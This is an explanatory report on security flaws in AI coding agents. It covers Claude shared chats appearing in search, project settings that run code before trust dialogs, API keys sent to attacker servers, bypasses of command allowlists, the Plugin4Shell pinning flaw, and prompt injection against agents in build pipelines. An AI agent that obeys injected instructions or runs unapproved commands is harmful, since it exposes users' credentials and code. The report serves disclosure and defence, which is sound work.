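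The exposure happened again because the first cleanup dealt only with the chats that Google had already listed. The robots.txt block remained, and it would have stopped Google from reading a noindex instruction, so Google could still list any newly posted chat. Search Engine Journal found the block still in place on July 27, 2026, after the chats had reportedly gone from the results. Their quick removal that month doesn't show that Anthropic had fixed the problem. Google told Android Authority that site owners can request fast removal of addresses from its results, and the BBC thought Anthropic had probably used such a tool.

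### Anthropic's current rules

Anthropic now states on its help page about public links that every shared chat carries a noindex instruction. The page doesn't mention robots.txt, so readers can't tell from it whether Google's crawler is allowed to read that instruction. Search Engine Journal's July 27 check appears to be the latest published.

Anthropic may have lifted the block, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic writes on its help page that search engines "drop dead and noindexed pages on their own recrawl schedule," which Google can do only if its crawler is allowed to fetch the page again. But Anthropic may just have been describing how search engines work in general. If the block is still there, shared chats could appear in Google a third time if people post links to them in public.

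Lifting the block for every crawler would let all of them read the full text of the chats, including crawlers that collect training data for AI models. WIRED notes that AI companies, including Anthropic, use robots.txt to keep competitors' crawlers off their chatbot sites. A website can set different rules for different crawlers, but in July Search Engine Journal found no separate rule for Google's crawler in Claude's robots.txt. Anthropic could add rules that let search crawlers read the noindex instruction and keep the others out.

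The help page advises anyone who finds their own chat in search results to turn off sharing, which disables the link at once. They can then use a Google tool for reporting outdated results to get the listing removed sooner. Search Engine Journal had said in July that users couldn't request removal themselves.

It is less clear whether search engines can index shared Artifacts. Anthropic's current help page, *Share artifacts*, doesn't mention search engines or noindex. According to an earlier version of the page, visitors had to sign in to view any Artifact except the older kind that users publish from a chat, which would have kept crawlers out of the newer ones. Anthropic has since dropped that requirement for most newer Artifacts shared with "Anyone with the link", so a crawler could now read them unless some other rule stops it.

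Users can now also invite specific people to an Artifact by email, and those people have to sign in to open it. Users with personal Claude accounts can't share chats this way.

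## How could opening a project folder run an attacker's code?

A developer could run an attacker's code just by starting a coding agent in a project the attacker had prepared. The attacker did this through the project's configuration, which looks like passive data but can include settings that make the agent start a program. Several versions of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code acted on such settings before the user had agreed to anything.

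### Settings that start programs

These settings have ordinary uses, such as having the agent tidy the formatting of every file it edits or connect to a team's database. But because the settings come with the project, anyone who can change the project can also change what the agent runs on other people's machines.

Developers may not notice a malicious change to a project's settings file. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), an account of Check Point's research on Claude Code, argues that developers think of configuration as information about a project and rarely review it as carefully as the program's code. An attacker could publish a useful-looking tool or tutorial for people to download, or propose a change to an existing project that includes a settings file among genuine improvements. Inside a company, an attacker who hijacked one account could reach everyone who works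 on the same code.

Code editors had this problem before coding agents did. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) asks users whether they trust a folder. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* explains that their answer determines whether the editor and its add-ons may run the project's code without explicit approval, and it advises anyone in doubt to stay in Restricted Mode. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to check a project's "executable configuration", including hooks and MCP server commands, before trusting the project.

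Claude Code shows a similar prompt when a user starts it in a new folder. The agent has to wait for the user's answer and make clear what "yes" will allow. At different times, Claude Code has failed to do each of these. In the case Check Point found, Codex showed no prompt.

### How a project could replace the user's Codex settings

Codex found its settings folder through an environment variable, a named value that programs read when they start. It also accepted such values from a file inside the project. *CVE-2025-61260* (Mill and Vanunu, 2025) showed that a project could use that file to point Codex to the project's own settings folder.

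Codex then followed the project's settings and immediately started any MCP servers (helper programs) they listed, without asking the user about the folder or the programs. In one demonstration, the helper program only created a file. Mill and Vanunu then replaced it with one that gave them remote control of the machine, and Codex started that without a prompt too.

OpenAI had assumed that the contents of the settings folder could be trusted, even though a project could choose the folder. Codex also didn't check an entry again when its contents changed. An attacker could therefore add a harmless helper program, let colleagues review and accept it, and replace it later.

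Check Point reported the flaw on August 7, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it that month in version 0.23.0. That version prevents a file in the project from moving Codex's settings into the project. Check Point tested the new version and found that the fix worked.

*CVE-2025-61260 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists version 0.23.0 as vulnerable, whereas Check Point says that version fixed the flaw. Check Point's account is more reliable here because its researchers tested that release, while the entry appeared almost eight months after the fix and cites Check Point's article. The entry may include 0.23.0 in the affected range by mistake.

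The fix blocked the one route that Check Point had demonstrated. OpenAI's current rule is broader. Codex loads project configuration only in projects the user trusts, regardless of how the settings reach it.

### Claude Code's hooks and the promise of permission

Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs at fixed moments, such as after every file edit or at the start of a session. Developers use them when they want something to happen every time without relying on the AI model to do it. A hook can also stop the agent from changing sensitive files. Claude Code read hooks from the project's settings file, so a stranger's project could contain its own hooks.

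Donenfeld and Vanunu tested this with a hook that opened the computer's calculator at startup, a common and harmless way to show that code has run. Claude Code first displayed its trust dialog, which contained the question "Do you trust the files in this folder?" and a note that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission." The researchers took this to mean that Claude Code would prompt them again before running anything. That was a natural reading, because Claude Code did prompt users before running ordinary commands during a session.

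They chose "Yes, proceed" and the calculator opened immediately. Claude Code hadn't shown them the hook or asked about it, and the session looked normal afterward.

Check Point reported this flaw in July 2025. Anthropic acknowledged in its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), that the warning "did not properly document" what "Yes, proceed" allowed. Version 1.0.87 had a clearer warning. Anthropic disclosed the flaw without a CVE number.

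The new warning told users more about what they were agreeing to, but a hook could still run once they agreed. Anthropic had evidently concluded that the problem was the dialog and that the hooks were working as intended. It told Check Point that it planned to add finer controls over such risks in the following months.

### Projects that approved their own helper programs

The clearer dialog also warned that Claude Code might run the commands in a project's MCP configuration. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought the warning would make it much harder to persuade someone to open a malicious project, so they looked for a way to run code without the user's consent.

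The flaw involved two settings that approve MCP servers, which are helper programs, in advance. One approves every server that a project defines, and the other approves servers by name. A team can use these settings to spare its members repeated approval prompts. But Claude Code accepted them from the project's own settings file, so whoever wrote a project could add a server and approve it on the user's behalf.

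When the researchers started Claude Code in such a project, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it. The code would already have run by the time a user chose "no".

This flaw became CVE-2025-59536. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* attributes it to a bug in the trust dialog and gives 1.0.111 as the first fixed version. From then on, MCP servers had to wait for the user's approval even if the project had already approved them. Anthropic still let projects include these approvals, which became the subject of another dispute in 2026.

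### How a project could collect the user's key

Claude Code has a setting for the address to which it sends its requests. Normally this is Anthropic's own server, but a company may want to route the traffic through its own gateway. Donenfeld and Vanunu changed the setting to send the traffic through a monitoring program on their own machine, so that they could watch what passed between Claude Code and Anthropic.

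They noticed that Claude Code was already sending requests while the trust dialog was on the screen. The requests appeared to include the names of files in the project and recent notes about changes to it. Every request also included the user's full API key for Anthropic's service, and whoever ran the receiving server could read it.

A project could set this address in its settings file. Opening a malicious project would then have sent the user's key to the attacker before the user answered the question about trust. Unlike the hooks and the MCP servers, this didn't run any of the attacker's code, so a security program watching for suspicious processes might have had nothing to detect.

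Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-21852, in version 2.0.65, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*. Donenfeld and Vanunu say that with the fix, Claude Code waits for the user to accept the trust dialog before it sends any requests. Utevsky, in *TrustFall*, an analysis by the AI security company Adversa, says instead that the fix bars projects from setting this address.

The difference matters to someone who accepts the dialog, because if Anthropic changed only the timing, a project that the user trusts could still redirect the traffic and receive the key. Check Point is probably the better source for what changed in that version because it worked with Anthropic on the fix, though Anthropic may also have added the ban.

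### Why one key could expose a team's files

Check Point expected the main danger to be that a thief could use a stolen key to run up charges on the owner's account. The researchers then looked at Workspaces, a feature Anthropic's business customers use to organize their projects and keys. Uploaded files belong to the whole workspace, and any of its keys can work with them, so a key stolen from one developer also gives access to files that colleagues uploaded.

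Anthropic let users download files that Claude's tools had created, but not files that people had uploaded. A key also lets its holder give Claude instructions, so the researchers got around this restriction by asking Claude to copy an uploaded file. The copy was identical to the original, and they could download it because it counted as Claude's work.

Donenfeld and Vanunu didn't think Anthropic had meant the restriction as a security barrier. Anyone who could upload files to a workspace was already a trusted member of the team and usually had the originals. That reasoning fails if someone steals the key. The thief could also delete the team's files, add misleading ones or fill the workspace's 100-gigabyte storage allowance.

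The researchers demonstrated this with two keys in a workspace they had set up themselves. In a real theft, the losses would depend on what the team kept in its workspace. If it held no uploaded files, the thief would get little beyond the account's credit. But a developer who opened a malicious project could put colleagues' files at risk, even if those colleagues never opened it.

### The same mistake in other parts of Claude Code

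Like Check Point, the code-checking company Sonar found that Claude Code acted on a project's contents too early. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two more ways Sonar found to run an attacker's code. The first involved Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. Claude Code ran Git to check the project's state before it displayed the trust dialog, and some settings in Git's configuration files name programs for Git to run.

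Anthropic's first fix was too narrow. Version 2.0.34 stopped running the Git command that Sonar had exploited, but version 2.0.50 was still running five others before the user answered. After several attempts, Nizry found one that could start an attacker's program.

The second route was through Claude Code's own project settings. One setting names a script that supplies the user's API key, and Claude Code ran that script at startup. Hooks could also run before the dialog appeared. This was worse than Check Point's finding, in which the user had to say yes first. Anthropic had fixed both routes by December 16, 2025, in version 2.0.71, which runs these operations only after the user answers.

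Nizry had already seen Git used in the same way to get around the trust question in VS Code and JetBrains editors. The CVE entries for those flaws date from 2021 and 2022.

In 2026, researchers found ways for a project to avoid the trust question. According to the version of Anthropic's March advisory published by GitLab, a project could request a mode in which Claude Code skips permission prompts, and this request also made Claude Code skip the trust dialog. A flaw published in April let a project pass as a folder that the user had already trusted. According to OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, Claude Code relied on one of Git's files to decide whether the user trusted a folder and didn't check the file's contents.

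Utevsky argues that Anthropic kept fixing individual settings without reviewing the general practice of letting projects control them. The record mostly supports this, most clearly in Sonar's case, where Anthropic blocked one Git command but let similar ones run. The April flaw is a little different because it was in the trust check and involved no Claude Code setting. But there too, Claude Code accepted information that a project supplied about itself.

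### What the trust dialogs tell users

Even if an agent waits for the user's answer, the user may still not understand what the question means. Utevsky compared the trust dialogs of the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI in research that Adversa published on May 7, 2026.

All four could start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder. In each one, the trust dialog opened with "yes" already selected, so the user could accept by pressing Enter. A server started this way can read saved passwords and files from other projects, and it runs before the AI model has done anything. The dialogs differed mainly in how much information they showed the user.

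| Agent | Mentions MCP servers? | Lists the servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Claude Code's dialog had become less informative since the previous year. The older version warned that a project's MCP configuration could execute code and let the user trust the folder while leaving MCP servers off. Version 2.1 replaced it with "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The new text adds that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here."

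Utevsky objects to the word "here," which suggests that the permission covers one folder, while an MCP server can reach anything the user can. The text at least mentions execution and no longer includes the phrase about permission that misled Check Point. But there is no warning that programs specified in the project may start right away.

Anthropic also handled a similar risk more cautiously. If a project's settings called for running without permission prompts, Claude Code showed a separate red warning with "No, exit" selected. It showed no such warning if the settings approved the project's own MCP servers. Utevsky considers the servers more dangerous because they run whatever program the attacker chooses, whereas turning off prompts only affects tools that Claude decides to use. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the red warning was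 extra protection in one of them.

Gemini CLI had the most informative dialog of the four. According to Google, the dialog also shows any settings that would override the user's own and flags dangerous ones, such as a setting that turns off the sandbox. But users see it only if they have turned on the trust feature.

Anthropic's current documentation describes a fuller dialog than the one Utevsky saw. The dialog now lists the permission rules a project would apply and the additional folders it would open to Claude. MCP servers that come with a project have their own approval prompt in interactive sessions, and a project's approval of its own servers now has no effect until the user trusts the folder. The documentation implies that such approvals take effect after that. If so, a user who trusts a folder might still not see the separate prompt, which was Utevsky's main complaint.

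Anthropic has also made it harder for a project to collect keys. If a project's configuration is set to pass the user's Anthropic or cloud credentials to a remote MCP server, Claude Code sends an empty value instead. This doesn't protect against a server that runs on the user's own machine, because that server can search for keys itself.

### Whether one answer can cover a whole project

Anthropic declined Adversa's report because it regards the trust dialog as the security boundary. In its view, a user who trusts a folder has consented to all of its settings, including those that start programs, so code that runs afterward is allowed. CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw because code ran before the user answered the dialog.

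In February 2026 the AI security company Mindgard told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that their agents kept trusting a folder after its configuration changed. None of them accepted this as a vulnerability, according to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Anthropic answered that trust extends to a project's future contents, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI's reviewer worried that more questions would tire users out, especially if several tools each asked their own. Google said the behavior was intended.

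The developers have a good argument, since most people who trust a project are about to run it, and a malicious project can do its damage then without an agent. A separate question about MCP servers therefore wouldn't protect them much. OpenAI's worry about tired users is also reasonable, since Anthropic found that people approved nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts.

But some people start an agent to find out what a stranger's project does before they run it. They have to answer the trust dialog before the agent has told them anything about the project, so they need an agent that is still useful after they say no. If the only alternative to "yes" is to close the program, many will choose "yes" just to get started. Gemini CLI avoids this in principle, because it keeps working in a folder that the user has declined to trust.

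Mindgard objects to how long the answer lasts. Someone who trusts a project in January also trusts changes made in July by people who joined after that, and no dialog mentions this. Code review may not help much, since a reviewer can easily overlook one changed word in a settings file, especially if they don't know that the word determines which program starts. Mindgard thinks agents should prompt users again when such settings change. It expects few extra prompts, because in most projects these files rarely change after setup.

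Mindgard cites VS Code as a product that already prompts users again when an MCP server's configuration changes. But according to Microsoft's current security advice, once users trust a project, its MCP servers can start without a separate prompt. Microsoft may have changed the product, or the two descriptions may apply to different situations, but VS Code is a less certain example than Mindgard suggests.

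Anthropic's rule is consistent, and it tells engineers clearly what may run before the user answers the dialog and what may run only afterward. But a user who says yes may not understand what they are agreeing to. Anthropic seemed to accept this in 2025, when it published an advisory about hooks that ran after the user had said yes, because the dialog hadn't explained what saying yes would allow. By that standard, the user's consent wasn't a sufficient answer to Utevsky's complaint about the shorter dialog.

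Neither Adversa nor Mindgard reports asking users what they thought the dialogs meant, so the claim that people misunderstand them rests mostly on the dialogs' wording. The claim is still plausible, because Check Point's researchers misread the 2025 dialog even though they were looking for security flaws. A list of the programs about to start would give users something specific to judge. Some would still press Enter without reading it, just as some ChatGPT users probably ticked a box about web searches without thinking about Google.

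## Why did agents approve one thing and run another?

Even after a user has trusted a project, a coding agent may check before acting whether the user has already allowed a command, whether a file is inside the project folder, or whether an add-on is the version someone reviewed. Several agents checked only a description of the action, such as the text of a command or the label of a version, and assumed it matched what would happen. When it didn't, the agent did something nobody had approved.

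Careful users had little protection against these flaws, because the agent either asked them about something harmless or didn't ask at all.

### Gemini CLI's list of allowed commands

Google released Gemini CLI on June 25, 2025. Two days later Tracebit, a company that makes decoys for detecting intruders, reported to Google that a stranger's project could get the agent to run commands without the user noticing.

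Gemini CLI normally asked for permission before running a command, but users could allow a command for the rest of the session, according to SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration*. This is sensible for a harmless command that the agent will need repeatedly, such as a text search.

The flaw was in how Gemini CLI recognized a command that the user had already allowed. It picked out one program name from the text of the request and compared it with the list of allowed commands. The shell, the program that carries out typed commands, then ran the whole request, including anything the check had missed. A user who had allowed text searches could therefore have unknowingly allowed much more.

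Tracebit combined this flaw with prompt injection and a display fault that could hide part of a command. In its demonstration, Gemini CLI described a project to the user while sending credentials from the machine to an outside server.

The attack worked in Gemini CLI's default mode without the user having to say they trusted the code. The user did have to allow a harmless-looking command for the session, so Tracebit called success likely but not certain. A user who approved each command individually would have seen another prompt.

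Google first rated the report low severity. On July 23 it raised the rating to "Priority One, Severity One," according to CyberScoop, and two days later it released a fix in version 0.1.14. By then several other people had independently found at least the flaw in the command check, so it can't have been very hard to find.

Before the fix, Gemini CLI checked only a single name in a command. Afterward, it required the user's approval for the additional programs that a request would start. It also displayed the part of the command that Tracebit had been able to hide.

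Google told Tracebit that its security model for Gemini CLI centered on sandboxing, and that anyone working without a sandbox saw a permanent red warning. Tracebit's researchers had seen the warning. But Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox unless the user set one up. Users without one depended most on the approval prompts, and they couldn't tell from a warning about a missing sandbox that those prompts were unreliable.

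Users also had trouble finding out afterward whether they had been attacked, because Gemini CLI's logs at the time seemed to include what the user had typed but not the agent's replies or the commands it ran.

### Two faulty checks in Claude Code

Tracebit also examined Codex and Claude and found neither vulnerable to its attack. It said both checked commands more thoroughly, and it found their models harder to mislead. A week after Tracebit published its findings, however, Anthropic disclosed a flaw in Claude Code's command check.

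These results don't necessarily conflict, because Tracebit may have tested a version that already had the flaw fixed. Anthropic had fixed it in version 1.0.20, and by the time of the disclosure had forced users off every version before 1.0.24, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025).

Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found this flaw and a related one. Beber's *InversePrompt* presents the work as a case of Claude unknowingly revealing how to get around its own restrictions.

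The flaw in the command check, CVE-2025-54795, let a command run without the approval prompt because Claude Code parsed the command incorrectly. To exploit it reliably, an attacker had to get their own text into the model's context, for example through a file that Claude Code would read. OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.7. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw on August 5, 2025 and recorded no exploitation, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025). CISA rated the possible technical impact as "total" but didn't consider the attack automatable.

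Beber's other finding, CVE-2025-54794, was a flaw in how Claude Code restricted itself to the folder where the user started it. It compared the beginning of a file's path with that folder's path. Two folders can have paths that begin the same way, so Claude Code could mistake a folder outside the project for one inside it. A sound check first finds the file's real location and then compares it with the folder's.

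An attacker needed a way to get text into the model's context, and a suitably named folder that already existed or that the attacker could create. GitLab credits Beber with the report. *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists Claude Code version 0.2.111 as the fix. INCIBE scores the flaw 9.1, or "critical", under version 3 of the CVSS system and 7.7, or "high", under version 4.

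### Why the same fault keeps coming back

Anthropic fixed both flaws, but similar ones kept turning up in other parts of Claude Code. In October 2025, it disclosed one that let Claude Code open files that users had explicitly told it not to open. The agent could reach them through a symbolic link, a small file that points to another, because its check on forbidden files didn't account for where the link led, according to OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025). The flaw was minor, with a severity score of 2.3.

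CVE-2026-24053 was another flaw in how Claude Code interpreted commands. It misread the clobber syntax in zsh, a common shell, and could write files outside the project without asking. Only zsh users were at risk, according to Corgea's *Claude Code has a Path Restriction Bypass via ZSH Clobber*.

The most recent case, from November 2026, affected Macs. Claude Code's sandbox confined the commands it ran, but its file-editing tools worked outside the sandbox. *Claude Code below 2.1.251*, a post by rulestack on a site for developers, explains that code inside the sandbox could redirect an edit so that it changed a file outside the project.

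These checks are hard to get right because a typed command is a short program. The shell can replace parts of it, combine it with other commands and send its output elsewhere, and two shells may treat the same text differently. To predict what a command will do, an agent has to interpret the text exactly as the shell will. Any difference in interpretation can let through a command the check should have blocked, and fixing one difference leaves the others in place. File paths cause a similar problem because one file can have several names.

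That doesn't fully excuse the developers, since programmers knew about these pitfalls long before coding agents existed. Researchers have also found them in many products. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026) grouped the flaws in their Black Hat Asia security conference talk, *Bad Vibes: Pwning Coding Agents 70 Times With The Same Bugs*, into command injection, file system vulnerabilities and sandbox escapes. "Pwning" is hackers' slang for taking control.

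A developer could make the agent ask the user about any command its check can't fully interpret. This would close many of the gaps but produce more of the prompts that many users seem to approve by reflex. Having a second AI model check commands instead, as Claude Code's auto mode does, spares users the prompts. But that model still has to judge a command before the shell runs it, so it could misread the command too.

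A sandbox avoids much of this difficulty because its limits apply no matter how a command is written. Even a disguised command can't send files to an outside server if the sandbox has no network access. But sandboxes have gaps too. In July 2026, the company Pillar Security reported escapes from leading agents' sandboxes and raised the problem of programs outside a sandbox that read an agent's output (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*).

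### What it means to pin a plugin

A plugin is an add-on that gives a coding agent new instructions or tools. Users install plugins from marketplaces, catalogues that list each plugin and where to download it. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, warns that installing a Claude Code plugin gives someone else's code full access to the user's terminal, files and environment variables. The marketplace has no central review, and Claude Code doesn't run plugins in a sandbox. Kapner writes that most developers install them without reading any of the code.

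For more safety, an organization can review a plugin and then pin it, which means telling the agent to install only the reviewed version. The marketplace identifies that version by its hash, a 40-character string that Git computes from the version's contents. Changing even one character of the code produces a different hash.

Suppose a company wants its developers to use a plugin that writes release notes. A reviewer reads the code on Monday, finds nothing wrong and pins that version in the company's marketplace. On Thursday an attacker takes over the plugin author's account and adds code that steals passwords. A developer who installs the plugin on Friday should still get Monday's version, because the pin contains that version's hash.

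Developers had good reason to rely on pinning. According to the technology website Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent describes a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in the plugin author's code repository.

### How Plugin4Shell broke that promise

On September 17, 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of Air Security disclosed a flaw they named Plugin4Shell. It affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't confirm that they had received it.

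Someone who controlled the plugin's repository, where its code is stored online, could therefore answer the request with different code. On Friday, the developer in the example would get Thursday's version, which contains the password-stealing code, but the agent would report that it had installed Monday's version.

Constantin describes a one-line fix. After downloading the plugin, the agent looks up the hash of the code it has, compares it with the pin, and stops the installation if they differ. An attacker who controls a repository can rename things in it, but the hash depends on the code itself, so they can't practically give altered code the same hash as the version the reviewer approved.

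This check is much easier than judging a command because the agent only has to check whether two 40-character strings match. Software developers also had a model to follow, since the standard download tools for the programming languages JavaScript and Go already record hashes and compare new downloads with them.

Air Security calls Plugin4Shell one design error that every major developer made. This is broadly right, although Gemini CLI failed at a slightly different step from the others. The most likely explanation is that the engineers assumed Git would always return the version they asked for. Git does this only if the request is unambiguous, and the person who controls the repository has some influence over whether it is.

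### Who was at risk from a swapped plugin

Air Security describes the attack as "zero-click" because the agent can install the malicious version without any action by the user. The description is fair for people who have already installed the plugin, but the attacker must also control the repository it comes from.

That control can end up with an attacker if the plugin's author turns malicious, someone steals the author's account, or the repository passes to a new owner. Air Security's earlier research suggests that this is a realistic danger. The company reports that repository takeovers affected 925 skills (add-ons made up mainly of instructions) that 134,000 agents were using.

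Plugin4Shell defeated the precautions of companies that review each plugin and pin the approved version to keep the code from changing. The flaw made that work useless without any visible sign. People who install unpinned plugins lost less, because they already accept that the code may change.

A careful marketplace couldn't fully solve the problem, because the agent downloads the plugins. According to Air Security, a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain hosts, which in practice would mean GitHub. That would exclude other hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't help Gemini CLI users.

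Some of the company's larger claims need more caution. Air Security sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and when it announced the flaw, it said that customers using them were not affected. Its figure of "millions of agents" refers to agents exposed to the flaw, not to attacks. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in AI agents, meaning the first in how add-ons reach users, but its own two earlier reports were about attackers who reached users through add-ons. Plugin4Shell differs from those cases mainly in that it defeated the usual defense against them.

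The central finding still stands. Air Security reports that Anthropic confirmed a fix, and OpenAI's public changelog for Codex includes an entry on verifying the versions of downloaded plugins.

The comparison guarantees that the developer gets the code the reviewer approved, but it doesn't catch problems the reviewer missed or cover plugins that nobody pinned.

### Which agents have a fix

Air Security found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four developers in June. Anthropic acted fastest, releasing its fix that month. The table shows where each developer stood at publication on September 17 and what Digital Matters found when it checked ten days later.

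| Agent | Position at publication | What Digital Matters found on September 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released June 16 | The release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; Air Security confirmed the fix on August 12 | The list of changes mentions the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix | No sign of a fix in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google confirmed this on August 4 | No change |

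Microsoft, which owns GitHub, doesn't appear to have announced a fix for Copilot since then. Until it does, a company that uses Copilot can't rely on a pin alone. Digital Matters advises companies to control who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pins refer to.

Google declined to fix the flaw in Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Its reasoning is part of a wider dispute over who should fix such flaws. The decision mainly affects business customers, who can still use Gemini CLI and are exposed to the flaw if they install plugins.

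Anthropic's fix was quick but easy to miss. The notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes, including smoother scrolling and faster plugin loading, but not the new check. The only source Digital Matters found connecting that version with the flaw is Air Security's account, which includes Anthropic's confirmation to the company. People whose copies update automatically would have received the fix, but a company that installs updates only when it sees a need would have had no reason to install this one for three months.

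The day after publication, the flaw also had no CVE number, and none of the four developers had issued an advisory. Digital Matters still found no CVE number or advisory on September 27. Many companies use software that checks for known vulnerabilities by CVE number, which could easily overlook a flaw without one.

Saying little at first was arguably reasonable, because a detailed note in June would have told attackers about a flaw that Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI still had. That reason largely stopped applying on September 17, when Air Security published the details, and from then on an advisory would mainly have helped the people who needed to update.

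### Five more advisories in October 2026

Between October 13 and 16, 2026, advisories appeared for four more coding agents and a kit for building agents. The German site KIberblick collected them in *Coding-Agenten* (2026). The agents were Mistral Vibe, from the French AI company Mistral; Junie CLI, from the programming-tool company JetBrains; ZCode, from the Chinese AI company Z.ai; and Roo Code, an add-on for code editors. The kit was Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK for Python.

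| Product | What went wrong | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | The command check and the shell read the same text differently | High (8.8) | Version 2.25.4, September 12 |
| Roo Code | The command check and the shell read the same text differently | High (8.8) | None |
| Junie CLI | It could run code through an untrusted project's MCP settings | High (7.8) | Version 26.8.3 |
| ZCode | It connected to a project's MCP servers without asking | High (7.8) | Unclear |
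| Claude Agent SDK | It passed on a value without checking it | Critical | Version 0.2.121, July 17 |

According to KIberblick, in all five cases the agent checks something other than what finally runs. That description fits Mistral Vibe and Roo Code exactly. Both checked commands against a list of allowed ones, as Gemini CLI had done in 2025, and both could approve a command they interpreted as harmless when the shell interpreted the same text differently. In Roo Code, this was dangerous only if the user had turned on automatic approval.

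The pattern fits the other products less well. Junie CLI and ZCode had the fault described earlier, in which a project's settings start programs, and KIberblick itself notes that there was no approval step to get around. In the finder's demonstration of the ZCode flaw, the agent also sent the user's ZCode credentials to an outside server.

The Claude Agent SDK is a borderline case because it interpreted text differently from Claude's command-line program but made no check that an attacker could bypass. A program built with the SDK can resume an earlier session by passing the session's identifier to the command-line program. The SDK treated any value it received as an identifier, but the command-line program could interpret certain values as startup options.

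Despite the "critical" rating, few users of the SDK were exposed. The flaw affected only applications that accepted a session identifier from an untrusted source, according to Security NEXT's Japanese news report *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026). Programs that created and stored their own identifiers were not affected.

Two clear cases in four days is still a lot for a fault that Google and Anthropic had both fixed in the summer of 2025. According to KIberblick, Mistral's product analyzed the structure of each command before deciding whether to allow it, which is more than a crude check, but it still missed something that the shell would run. KIberblick concludes that an approval list protects users only as well as the agent can parse commands.

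Users of Mistral Vibe and the Claude Agent SDK who updated promptly had the fix before the flaw was made public. Mistral published its advisory one month after the fix, and the SDK's advisory came three months after. Roo Code's users have no fix to install. Its developers released the last version on May 15, 2026 and archived the project the next day, but people can still install it and it still runs commands. KIberblick advises its users to switch to a maintained agent.

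## What changed when coding agents ran unattended in build pipelines?

In 2026 researchers showed that people with no special access to a project could use the coding agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's build pipelines to attack the companies' own code repositories. One of the flaws was a programming error that an attacker could exploit without involving the AI model. To exploit the others, the attacker also had to trick the model through prompt injection.

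### Why a pipeline is a harder setting

Most of the cases involve GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. A project's maintainers write a workflow, a file listing the steps to run when, for example, someone reports a bug. GitHub runs these steps on a machine called a runner. Microsoft explains that the runner may hold cloud credentials and keys for publishing software, as well as the project's code.

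An ordinary workflow does the same thing every time, whereas an agent decides what to do after reading whatever triggered it. Suppose the maintainers of a popular program receive dozens of bug reports a day and add an agent that reads and labels each new issue (GitHub's word for a report or request). Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, and can therefore start the agent and choose what it reads. Strangers can also submit a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which another agent may review.

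On a developer's machine, an attacker has to wait for someone to open a malicious project, and the agent may still ask before it runs a command. In a pipeline, the attacker chooses when the agent starts. Nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, so the maintainers have to decide in advance what the agent may do. In a public project, the workflow file is also public, so an attacker can read those rules before an attack.

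*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) applies Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to pipelines. The term describes an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. An issue-labeling agent easily meets all three conditions, because it has access to the project's keys, reads what strangers write and can post publicly.

Running agents in build pipelines has some security advantages. GitHub usually discards the machine that runs a job when the job ends, so an attacker can't stay on it for long. According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub also withholds secrets by default from jobs started by pull requests from forks, the copies of a project in which outsiders usually prepare their changes. But maintainers can override that default, and it didn't protect the agents that read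 issues.

### Gemini CLI trusted every folder when nobody was there

On April 24, 2026, Google published an advisory about Gemini CLI with a severity score of 10.0. The advisory, GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, covers two flaws. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces it in full.

The first flaw was in workspace trust. With no user present to confirm that the folder was safe, Gemini CLI automatically treated the folder as trusted. If the workflow had just fetched a stranger's pull request, the folder contained settings from that pull request, and malicious values in them could run the attacker's code. Researchers had found the same flaw on developers' machines, but there the attacker had to persuade someone to open the project.

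Novee Security, which reported the flaw, said the attacker's code ran before the agent's sandbox started, according to The Hacker News (2026). The sandbox therefore gave no protection. Kovacs, in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks*, points out that the attack also involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model.

The second flaw was in how Gemini CLI handled the list of tools that maintainers permit it to use. Its "yolo" mode approves every action automatically, which is convenient in a pipeline because nobody is there to answer prompts. In that mode, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list, so a maintainer who had permitted one harmless command had in effect permitted all commands. An attacker still had to get the model to run a harmful command, for example by putting instructions in an issue.

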